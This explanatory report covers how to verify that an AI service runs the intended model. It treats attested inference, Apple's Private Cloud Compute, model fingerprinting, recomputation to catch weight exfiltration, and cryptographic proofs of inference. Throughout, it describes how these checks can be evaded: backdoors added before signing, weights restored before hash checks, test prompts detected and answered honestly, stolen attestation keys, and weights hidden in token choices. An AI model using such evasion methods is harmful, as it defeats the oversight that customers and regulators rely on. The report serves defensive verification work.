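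With ECC on, their attack caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each made the GPU unusable until it was reset. Sometimes three bits flipped together, and ECC produced a wrong value without reporting an error. Even when the GPU detected an error, it kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data. The team used these weaknesses to gain higher privileges despite ECC, which NVIDIA recommends as the main defence. All four card models they tested use GDDR6 memory, so the results don't show that the attack works on cards with a different type of memory, such as the A100.

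An honest server could check for such changes by periodically rehashing its GPU memory. At the speed estimated for Sentry, a two-second check every ten minutes would use about 0.3% of the GPU's time. It would detect a stray bit flip, but the model could give wrong answers for up to ten minutes before then. An attacker who can write to all of the GPU's memory could restore the weights before each check or interfere with the hashing itself.

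### Models altered before signing

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but not that the model was sound when the developer signed it. If someone adds a backdoor during training, the developer hashes and signs the altered weights, and every later hash and signature check passes. Repeating the quantization doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because it reproduces the same quantized copy of the altered model.

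Insiders have the easiest access at this stage. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. Signing earlier can reduce this risk. Sigstore proposes that training software sign a model automatically whenever it saves one, so that any later change to the saved files invalidates the signature. An insider who can change the training data or the training program can still alter the model before the first save.

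## Signed inference programs and attested model serving

The inference program loads a model's weights and uses them to answer requests. It adds the system prompt, chooses each piece of the answer and handles everything the user types. Someone who modifies this program can change the answers or copy users' messages without altering the weights.

Vendors can sign an inference program like any other software. The signature shows that someone with the vendor's private key approved those exact bytes, but not that any machine is running them. On an ordinary server, the operating system or the software that manages containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs) checks the signature at launch. The operator's administrators configure that check, so they can turn it off or add their own key to the trusted list, then start a different program. The signed file can stay on the disk,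 and if a customer asks for proof, the operator can send that file with its genuine signature and correct hash.

A launch check therefore protects an honest operator against an adversary who can only change files, but it doesn't protect the customer against the operator or against an intruder who has the operator's rights.

### From the source code to the customer's connection

Suppose a hospital sends patient notes to a company that runs a language model. The hospital wants evidence that the company uses the program and weights it has published. That evidence requires a chain of five links, each preventing a different substitution.

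The chain starts with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same program, byte for byte. Without it, the vendor could publish harmless source code and ship a program compiled from something else. Microsoft's TDX machines lack a reproducible build for one layer, so customers can read that layer's source but can't rebuild it.

The vendor then publishes the program's hash in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. This stops the vendor from secretly giving the hospital a different, validly signed version while everyone else gets the one experts have reviewed. Google's Project Oak has a scheme of this kind, which ties a program's measurement to a signed endorsement in a public log, according to *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026).

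Next, the processor measures the program while loading it into a TEE, and signs the measurement together with the hospital's challenge. The operator can no longer run an unsigned program while showing the hospital the signed file, because the measurement comes from what the processor loaded. In a protected virtual machine, the measurement covers only the initial memory, so that memory must contain either the inference program or software that hashes the program before starting it.

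The measured program then hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the digest in the signed report. This prevents the operator from substituting an altered model, or a smaller and cheaper one. The processor signs the digest without checking it, so the hospital can trust the digest only because it knows which program computed it. An altered program could load other weights and still report the digest of the genuine ones.

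Finally, the TEE creates a key pair and includes the public key in the report, and the hospital encrypts its notes to that key. Otherwise, the operator could show the hospital a report from an honest machine and send the notes to a different one.

In the notation used earlier for SGX quotes, the hospital receives

Sign_sk(H(program) || challenge || H(weight digest || public key))

The hospital also has to decide how strictly to check the program's hash. Google's Confidential Space, a service for running containers in TEEs, verifies a container's signatures and reports the signers' keys. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that a customer can then accept anything from a trusted signer instead of updating the expected hash at every release. But this weakens the protection of a public log, because a special version for one customer or an old version with a known flaw could also have a valid signature.

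### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built most of this chain into a service for ordinary phone users. It announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, as Willison (2024) recorded at the time, to handle requests that are too demanding for the phone's own model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a phone decides whether to trust a server:

1. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code in each release in an append-only public log.
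2. When a server starts, its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads a list of permitted code that Apple has signed. Nothing can add to the list while the server is running. Similar protection covers the model files.
3. The server sends the phone its signed measurements and a public key.
4. The phone looks for a matching release in the log. It encrypts the key to the user's request only for servers that match.

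Here the phone enforces the check before it sends any data. An operator who starts unlisted software on a server gets no readable requests.

The link between source code and program is weaker. Apple publishes the compiled software of every production release, but the source code of only some security-critical parts, so researchers mostly work from compiled code. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, they can check the log for consistency, download a release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it or once relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. A harmful release could therefore process requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. Its measurement would stay in the log, so Apple couldn't later deny having approved it.

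A matching measurement also doesn't mean the software is sound. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from a security company that shares its name with Gan and Ghodsi's hashing tool, describes a flaw in the servers' start-up code that let an attacker write files with full privileges and redirect some operating data. The chain doesn't prevent this, because checks on approved software can miss changes to the configuration data the software reads. thespacelab.tv's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Could Let Attackers Write Files as Root* (2026) reports that the exposed data included timings and token counts but not the full text of prompts. It also reports that Apple has fixed the flaw and that no public evidence shows its use against real users. The researcher, who received $150,000, found the flaw with Apple's own research tools, which is good evidence that publishing the software helps.

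Apple also plans for attackers who can open a server. Staff photograph the components at high resolution before sealing each server and activating a tamper switch. They check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. The server gets a certificate only after these checks, and phones do not send data to servers without one.

If an attacker still breaks into a server, the phones' choice of servers limits the damage. A third-party relay hides the user's network address, and each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of servers. If an attacker controls one of 1,000 servers and each phone uses a random group of ten, the attacker can decrypt at most 1% of requests and can't choose whose.

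In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where Apple doesn't own the buildings or make the chips. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), the new servers combine Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still has to approve all the software, and it keeps an append-only ledger of every machine in the fleet. Components that could leak user data rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

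These additions address the weaknesses that TEE.fail exposed. With two independent roots of trust, a stolen Intel key is not enough to forge all the evidence. The ledger could also expose a report from a borrowed GPU, if some part of the system rejects unlisted hardware. But the full protections weren't in place at the start. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple planned to add them gradually during beta testing.

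### Evidence for each answer

An iPhone checks which software a server runs before sending it a request, but it doesn't receive a signed statement that this software, with a particular model and system prompt, produced a particular answer. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system that issues such statements. They designed it for parties who want to ask questions about each other's private data, such as a physician querying someone else's database of patient notes.

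The model runs inside a TEE that spans an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The system issues three main attestations, each of which includes the verifier's challenge n:

- Model: σ_M = Sign(H(weights), n)
- Input: σ_in = Sign(H(input), n)
- Answer: σ_inf = Sign(H(system prompt, σ_in, σ_M, answer), n)

The attestation for the answer incorporates the other two, so the operator can't combine a genuine model attestation with an answer from a different model. It also covers the system prompt the model actually received, which a signature on a stored prompt can't do. If the prompt is secret, its owner can publish a hash of it in advance. The verifier can then compare that hash with the one in the attestation to confirm that the prompt hasn't changed since, without learning its contents.

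After the model finishes, a measurement script inside the TEE hashes the inputs and the answer. The processor signs these hashes but doesn't monitor the computation that produced the answer. The evidence is therefore only as trustworthy as the script and the software around it, so a verifier has to check the measurement of that software as well as the hashes. The script also hashes the weights only once, at startup. If an intruder inside the TEE or a memory fault changed them later, subsequent attestations would still contain the original hash.

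Duddu and He found that hashing the weights of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 58 to 65 seconds per model. If the 8-billion-parameter model used two bytes per weight, the script processed about 274 MB per second. At that rate, hashing a 140 GB model would take about eight and a half minutes at each restart.

Creating hardware-signed evidence for the answers added 0.02% to 0.18% to the running time. These percentages are especially small because the work was slow: an answer took two to three seconds to generate, and a second model then spent 8.6 seconds checking it for private information. In the test where several parties compared private lists, creating the evidence took 6 to 11 milliseconds per party. Adding 10 milliseconds to a service that answers in one second would increase its running time by 1%, which is still small.

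The system can spread one hardware signature over several parties. With four parties, it hashes each one's question and answer to get L_A, L_B, L_C and L_D, and signs only

H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D))

Party C receives L_D and H(L_A, L_B), computes the same value and checks the signature, without seeing anyone else's data.

To reduce overhead further, the TEE can create its own signing key, have the hardware attest to it once, and sign all later statements with it. This reduced the added time to between 0.001% and 0.014%. But the key is in memory that software in the TEE can read. An attacker who exploited a flaw in that software might copy the key and sign false statements elsewhere, much as Hristozov and colleagues' malware kept an old attestation key. If the hardware signed each statement, the attacker would have to keep control of software inside the TEE to get false statements signed.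 Hardware signing already adds little overhead, so the extra saving seems to matter only for a very busy service.

### Models on a user's device

A phone or other small device usually can't run a large model inside a TEE. Arm's TrustZone, the most common TEE on such devices, offers only 10 to 32 MB of protected memory, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB even at four bits per weight. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025) instead runs the model in ordinary memory and uses a small enclave to check parts of it. The method is meant for a manufacturer that installs its own model and doesn't want a reseller to replace it.

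Before shipping the device, the manufacturer slightly adjusts each layer of the model to embed a watermark, a hidden pattern of bits. To check layer i, the enclave gives it a secret test input a and decodes the output with a secret matrix W_i. The layer passes only if

decode(W_i, layer_i(a)) = B_i

where B_i is the expected pattern, about 20 bits long on average. The enclave gets its memory from a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system, and had 512 MB in the experiments. By default, it checks a few randomly chosen layers after every 100 tokens (pieces of text) that the model generates. If a layer fails, the enclave stops the model and resets the device.

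Zhang and colleagues tested six models, each at two levels of compression. Every layer of every watermarked model passed. In models without the watermark, 56% to 81% of the bits were right by chance, but no layer had every bit right. The team then retrained four of the 32 layers in one model, and exactly those four failed.

Because each check covers only some layers, an altered model may pass for a while. If the model has L layers, of which t are altered, and each check covers k, the chance that r checks all miss the alterations is

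(C(L − t, k) / C(L, k))^r

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 32 layers, four of them altered and four checked at a time, one check misses all the alterations 57% of the time. A 1,000-token conversation includes ten checks, which brings the chance down to about 0.35%. If the attacker alters only one layer, however, ten checks miss it 26% of the time.

The formula also assumes that an altered layer always fails the watermark check. A watermark can survive a small edit to the weights, and the experiments don't establish how small an edit has to be to go unnoticed. The watermark is therefore better suited to recognising the manufacturer's model than to proving that nobody has changed it. The enclave already copies the chosen layers into protected memory, so it could presumably detect more by hashing them there, since a hash would change with any edit.

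The checks made the model 8% to 9% slower on average, whereas running the whole model inside protected memory made it several times slower.

A reseller could still try a copy attack, running the checks on the genuine model while serving the user a different one. To prevent this, the hypervisor monitors which memory the running model uses, but it relies on information from the operating system. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that both the operating system and the enclave are trustworthy. Their scheme can stop a reseller who replaces the model without changing the rest of the device's software, but it offers no assurance against a software-level adversary.

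### Who supplies the verifying code

Every make of TEE has its own report format, so a verifier needs separate code to check each one. Trustee, an open-source verifier, has 11 such modules, and a flaw in any of them could compromise its verification of every platform. With TrustMee, the machine being verified supplies or specifies the code that checks its report.

TrustMee's verifier runs on a separate machine and doesn't take the supplied code on trust. This differs from Ivanti's appliances, where intruders could replace the key that verified the manifest. TrustMee's verifier hashes the code before running it and includes the hash in its result, along with the signer's key if there is one. The verifier's policy lists the acceptable hashes or signers for each platform. An adversary can send a program that approves everything, but a properly configured policy will reject its result.

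The verifier must choose the policy without relying on the supplied code's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could label a false report as Intel evidence and have the verifier check it against Intel's rules. Supermicro's controllers failed in a similar way because an unverified table determined what their signature check covered. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues also run the supplied code in a sandbox that limits its computing time and access to files and the network, so it can't take over the verifier.

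The sandbox adds little time. TrustMee took 3.67 times as long as Trustee's own module to verify AMD reports, but leaving the cryptography to the verifier reduced the extra time to under 3 milliseconds. TrustMee verified Intel reports slightly faster than the existing modules did because it used a different library.

TrustMee can't detect faults in an approved program. If the policy approves a signer rather than an exact hash, an attacker could also supply an old version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the signatures need expiry dates and the verifier has to check for revocation. TrustMee also leaves others to decide which signers to trust. If the hospital lets the company that runs the model write this policy, the company can approve its own checking program.

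### When the operator is the adversary

A regulator might want similar evidence from the company, and Duddu and He name regulators as possible verifiers. Suppose the law allows companies to run only models that have passed a safety test. A signed digest of the weights would let the regulator confirm that an approved model produced an answer, without the company handing over its users' messages. Two states could use the same kind of evidence to verify an agreement on AI.

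In both cases, the party under examination owns the machines. When Duddu and He call the server untrusted, they mean the software outside the TEE. They assume everyone trusts the TEE and its manufacturer, and they exclude side-channel attacks. A company with physical access to its own servers could attack the hardware, extract an attestation key as in TEE.fail, and sign a report that names the approved model while running another. SAGE's timed checksum wouldn't help the regulator either, because it depends on a trustworthy party managing the hardware.

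A regulator would probably have to add procedures like Apple's. Its inspectors could examine each server before it is sealed, record the processor's identity and check the seals later. Apple runs its procedures itself, and it also designs the chips in its data centres, certifies their keys, approves the software and writes the phone software that performs the check. Outsiders have the public log, the published software, the observer and an Apple-commissioned audit of the provisioning system. These make it harder for Apple to deceive its users undetected, but users still have to trust it.

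The arrangement with Google divides these roles better. Google owns the machines, but it can't approve the software or sign on Intel's behalf. A regulator would want at least the same separation from the company it regulates. Rival states may find this hard to arrange, because a manufacturer under one state's control could certify keys that aren't in any of its chips, and the other state couldn't detect this cryptographically.

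Even if nobody can forge a report, the company can choose which machines to report on. It could run the approved model on attested servers and a forbidden one elsewhere, and every report would be genuine. Private Cloud Compute avoids this problem because users' phones refuse to send requests to unlisted servers. A regulator could copy this for public services by requiring customers' software to reject unattested answers. But if the company's own staff use the forbidden model, no independent customer can refuse the connection. The regulator would then need a complete list of the company's machines, and would have to verify that it was complete by other means, such as purchase records and inspections.

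## Checking a model's outputs instead of its software

A verifier who can't get trustworthy evidence about a server's software can test its answers instead. If a company claims to serve a particular model, the server's answers should be ones that model could have produced. A cheaper or altered model will usually answer differently.

The difference can be hard to measure because a language model's word choice is partly random, so even an honest server often gives different answers to the same question. The methods below differ in how they handle this randomness and in whom the verifier still has to trust.

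### Fingerprinting a model with one-word questions

Many customers reach a model through a reseller, who could save money by secretly substituting a smaller one. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights.

Bruckner's own test relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. Over 30 requests for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. A set of such habits works as a fingerprint:

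1. The verifier puts a list of one-word questions to a copy of the model that it trusts, such as the developer's own service, and repeats each question many times.
2. It does the same with the service under test.
3. For each question, it measures the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. It averages the distances and accepts the service if the average is below a threshold.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of answer x in the two sets, and M(x) is the average of the two shares, the distance is

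½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always outputs 42 and the other outputs 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the distance is about 0.31.

The full list has 40 combinations of ten questions and four languages. Bruckner tested 165 models this way for $34.44. Two halves of the same model's answers had a median distance of 0.14, compared with 0.46 for different models. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, the full list wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors. The error rate was 9.5% with 16 combinations repeated 15 times each (240 queries), and 10.6% with eight combinations (about 120 queries).

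That is impressive for a test that costs a few cents at most, but it isn't accurate enough to prove that a particular service is dishonest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services are dishonest. At an error rate of 7.3%, the test would flag about 46 of them and about 69 honest ones. It is better suited to deciding which services to investigate further.

Differences between honest providers also make the result harder to interpret. When two providers served the same model, the median distance rose to 0.23, and 10 of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that these differences may have innocent explanations, such as an update or an openly agreed form of compression. The main test used different models as impostors, not compressed copies of the claimed one, so the 7.3% figure may not apply to a reseller who compresses the genuine model to save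 money.

### A provider that recognises the test

Bruckner distinguishes three grades of dishonest provider:

- An oblivious provider substitutes another model and doesn't look at what customers send.
- A filtering provider recognises test prompts and has the genuine model answer them.
- An emulating provider tries to imitate the genuine model's habits on any question of this kind.

The test works against an oblivious provider. Bruckner argues that emulating the model isn't worthwhile, because imitating its answers to arbitrary questions would take about as much work as running it. A provider also can't rely on a list of known prompts to filter out the test, because an auditor can keep rewording the questions and mix them with ordinary requests.

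A provider could still filter out an auditor's questions. Bruckner left an experiment on reworded questions to future work, and a provider may not need a list of the questions. It could have the genuine model answer every request for a single word, at very little cost, and use the cheap model for long answers, where most of the savings are. A provider could also easily notice the repeated questions. In Bruckner's data, 13.4% of requests triggered a provider's cache, which reuses work when a prompt begins like an earlier one. An auditor could spread the questions over many accounts and days, but the fingerprint would still cover only one-word answers.

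### Recomputing a sample of real answers

A provider can't give test prompts special treatment if any real request may turn out to be a test. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for an AI company whose inference server an intruder controls. The intruder wants to steal the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. This requires changing the words the server returns, and a check that detects such changes can also detect other kinds of interference.

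1. A gateway outside the intruder's control logs every request and answer, along with the seed, the starting value for the server's pseudo-random numbers.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the request and the recorded answer, and works out which token the seed should have selected at each position.
4. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to choose.

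Recording the seed removes most of the randomness. In one common method, the server selects the token t with the largest value of

log p_t + g_t

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to token t, and g_t is noise computed from the seed. The same probabilities and seed always give the same token.

But two untampered runs can produce slightly different probabilities. Computers round the results of addition, so (a + b) + c may not exactly equal a + (b + c), and the order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. If "cat" has a total of 2.31 and "dog" has 2.30, rounding can change which one wins, but it won't make "piano" win with 0.40. The verification server therefore estimates how likely each recorded token was to win if small errors had shifted the totals. It accepts near-ties and flags tokens that should have lost by a wide margin.

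It feeds the recorded answer into the model and judges each token given the ones before it. Generating the answer again wouldn't work, because one different token would change everything after it. Feeding the answer in also lets the model process all the positions at once, typically with 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating text.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with up to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts and found that only about 2% of tokens were near-ties, which severely limits how much an intruder can hide. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a freely chosen token carries 17 bits, so a 500-token answer could carry 8,500 bits. If the intruder can only choose between two tokens at 2% of positions, the same answer carries about 10 bits.

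For the largest model, the measured limit was less than 0.5% of the information an unchecked server could send. The researchers estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The limit counts every token the check would accept, so a real intruder would probably send less. But they didn't test an intruder who searches for prompts with unusually many near-ties.

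The false-alarm rate is unclear, because the abstract gives it as below 1% and the list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token, a 500-token answer would contain up to five false alarms on average at 1%, but only about one answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01%. A security team would have to decide how many flagged tokens justify an investigation.

Recomputation can be much more sensitive than fingerprinting. Rinberg and colleagues report that, in parallel work, the same scoring method distinguished a model compressed to four bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

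The system works only if the verification server runs its own code correctly, the log is complete, and nobody can predict or influence which records the server picks. The intruder must also have no other way to send data out, such as varying the timing of answers. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can break into the inference server may be able to break into the verification server too. They suggest isolating the verification server from the network, running it in a trusted execution environment, or using a copy of the code from before the break-in.

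These assumptions are plausible for a company that wants to catch an intruder. They don't help a customer who distrusts the company, because the company runs the gateway and the verification server. An outside auditor could run both, but would need a copy of the weights, which the developer may refuse to share if they are secret. If the weights are published, the auditor needs only the hardware to run the model.

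### Committing to intermediate values

A customer without the weights can ask the server to commit to its calculations before the customer decides which part to inspect. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, built a protocol on this idea. A neural network consists of layers of nodes, and in simplified form the value of node j is

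a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

where the a_i are values from the previous layer, the w_ij are weights, and φ is a fixed function. The protocol works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which has the same role as a signed digest of them.
2. The server answers the request and commits to the values of all the nodes. It uses a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets it reveal any single value later but not change it.
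3. The customer picks a random path through the network, from an output node back to the input.
4. The server reveals the values and weights along the path, and the customer checks the equation at each node.

The path has to reach the input because the input is the only part the server can't fabricate. Checking isolated nodes would also work badly because two related models often differ very little in their early layers.

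The main attraction is speed. Anchuri and colleagues compared their protocol with zkLLM, which produces a full cryptographic proof, on a model with 7 billion parameters:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Server's main work | 5.8 milliseconds | 388.3 seconds |
| Size of the proof | about 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Customer's work | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |

Checking a random path detects a server that runs another model and reports that model's real values. In a test on 25 texts, the values from the base version of Llama-2-7B didn't fit the weights of the chat version on any path examined. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge values that would fit. None came close on about 3.5 million paths, but this is evidence only about the attacks they tried.

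A more careful adversary could compute nearly everything correctly and change one node. If the widest layer has N nodes, checking a single path detects the change with probability at most 1/N. One node can be enough to change the answer, because the last layer has one node per vocabulary token, and raising one value can change which token comes next. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the customer would need to check about 96,000 random paths for a 95% chance of detection. The customer could check the whole last layer instead, but the adversary could then make the change one layer earlier. Anchuri and colleagues leave protecting language models against such adversaries as an open problem.

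*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that checks larger pieces of a model, each a block of several layers. The provider hashes the values that pass from one block to the next and sends the hashes to the client. Later, the client chooses a block. A trusted execution environment on the provider's premises recomputes it and compares the result with the recorded values, without revealing the weights to the client.

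If the input and weights are right but the answer is wrong, at least one block must be inconsistent. A 32-layer model split into blocks of four layers has eight blocks, so checking one at random has at least a 1 in 8 chance of finding the fault, however small the change. Those odds are far better than 1 in 32,000, but recomputing a block takes more work than checking a path.

This holds only if the comparison is precise enough. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, ordinary rounding errors were so large that an adversary could hide harmful changes among them. A 32-bit format reduced the errors by three to four orders of magnitude, and they regard it as the minimum for checking inference. However, it doubles the memory needed for the model's weights.

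Jin and colleagues also used AFTUNE to check fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Recording the evidence made fine-tuning 11% to 36% slower for two language models, and rechecking one block took 21 to 122 seconds. They exclude attacks on the trusted execution environment, so a provider who can extract its keys, as in TEE.fail, could forge the result of the check.

Correct intermediate values also don't prove that the server returned the right token. Rinberg and colleagues point out that, under some earlier methods, a provider could write any text, run it through the genuine model and report the model's real values. To rule this out, the verifier also has to check each token choice against a seed that the provider can't change afterwards.

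A customer who can hire two providers, at least one of them honest, can settle disagreements more simply. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which both providers commit to every step of the computation. If their answers differ, a referee compares their commitments at the middle step, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and repeats this until one step remains. The referee can compute that step itself. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. The protocol fails if the two providers collude.

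### The cost of a complete proof

A cryptographic proof of inference offers more protection against an operator who owns the hardware than any other method of checking a model. The proof covers every step, so detection doesn't depend on a random check landing on the altered one. No one has to trust the server or its manufacturer, and even an adversary who opens the machine can't prove a false result. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

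The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. Anchuri and colleagues put zkLLM's proving time at around 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one, using 32 processor threads and only 16 tokens of text. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work into separate proofs for parts of each layer. Proving one such part took about 6.3 seconds in a small model, so proving that part for every layer of a 12-layer model would take about 76 seconds if one machine did them in turn, not counting the other parts.

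Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by the time they take per parameter and token:

- zkLLM: 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for a model with 13 billion parameters
- Sable: 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds for a model with 32 billion parameters

At these rates, zkLLM needs about 0.39 seconds per token, so its 15 minutes cover a text of roughly 2,000 tokens. Sable would need 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens on its larger model. Part of the improvement comes from a faster GPU. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, so a company that keeps its weights secret might not accept them. *Sable* reports that another system, FlashProve, takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter with zero knowledge.

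The several minutes that researchers often quote for proving an answer are out of date for the fastest systems. Proving every answer would still burden a busy service, because each request would need many seconds of GPU time beyond what answering it takes. But a verifier could ask for proofs of only a few answers, chosen after the server has committed to all of them.

### How many answers to check

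Suppose an adversary alters a fraction f of all answers and the verifier checks s of them, chosen at random. Each check misses the adversary with probability 1 − f, so the chance that at least one check hits an altered answer is

1 − (1 − f)^s

If the adversary alters 1% of answers and the verifier checks 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is always close to 3/f:

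| Share of answers altered | Chance of detection with 100 checks | With 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.3% | about 300,000 |

The chance of detecting a substituted model hardly depends on the total number of answers, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A reseller who uses a cheap model for one request in ten is therefore easy to catch, even on a service with millions of users.

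The formula assumes that a check always detects an altered answer. If it does so only with probability d, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − df)^s. If each check covers one AFTUNE block in eight, d may be as low as 1/8, and the 300 checks that gave a 95% chance would give 31%. If a check also wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, those 300 checks produce about three false alarms, which is also the expected number of altered answers among them.

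An adversary who knows which answers the verifier will check can defeat the calculation by answering those honestly and altering only the rest. The fraction f is then zero within the sample, so no number of checks will detect the cheating. A provider cheats this way when it detects the queries used in fingerprint tests and answers them honestly. The verifier can prevent this by choosing the sample only after the server has answered and committed to any evidence, as Rinberg and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both require.

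The adversary can also alter so few answers that a random sample will probably miss them. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day, and an intruder alters ten of them, all for one customer. Checking 10,000 random answers gives only a 10% chance of finding an altered one. If the customer receives 1,000 answers a day and has 300 of them checked, the chance is at least 95%. So a customer with reason to fear a targeted attack shouldn't rely on checks spread over the whole service. If a single altered answer could do serious harm, the customer needs a check on every answer.

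### What correct answers leave open

Even checking every answer can show only that the declared model produced those answers from the stated inputs. The check would miss a backdoor that was in the weights before signing, because the trusted copy has it too. If the backdoor is only on the server, as a ShadowLogic backdoor might be, recomputing a sample of answers can detect it, but only if the sample includes an answer that the attacker's secret phrase affected. Fingerprint questions without the phrase would never reveal it.

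Copying data doesn't change a model's answers, so output checks can't detect an operator who runs the approved model correctly but saves every message that users send. Rinberg and colleagues limit what an intruder can hide in the answers, but they assume that the intruder has no other connection to the outside. A hospital that wants to keep patient notes private therefore can't replace an attested server with any of these checks.

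Hidden extra computation is equally hard to rule out. The server could run a second model on the same request, or use its spare capacity for something unrelated, and still return correct answers. Bruckner found that some chat services charged for 40 to 60 tokens when the visible answer was a single word. The extra tokens suggest that the model did hidden work before answering, but the customer can't tell from the answer what that work was. A dishonest provider could also leave the extra tokens off the bill.
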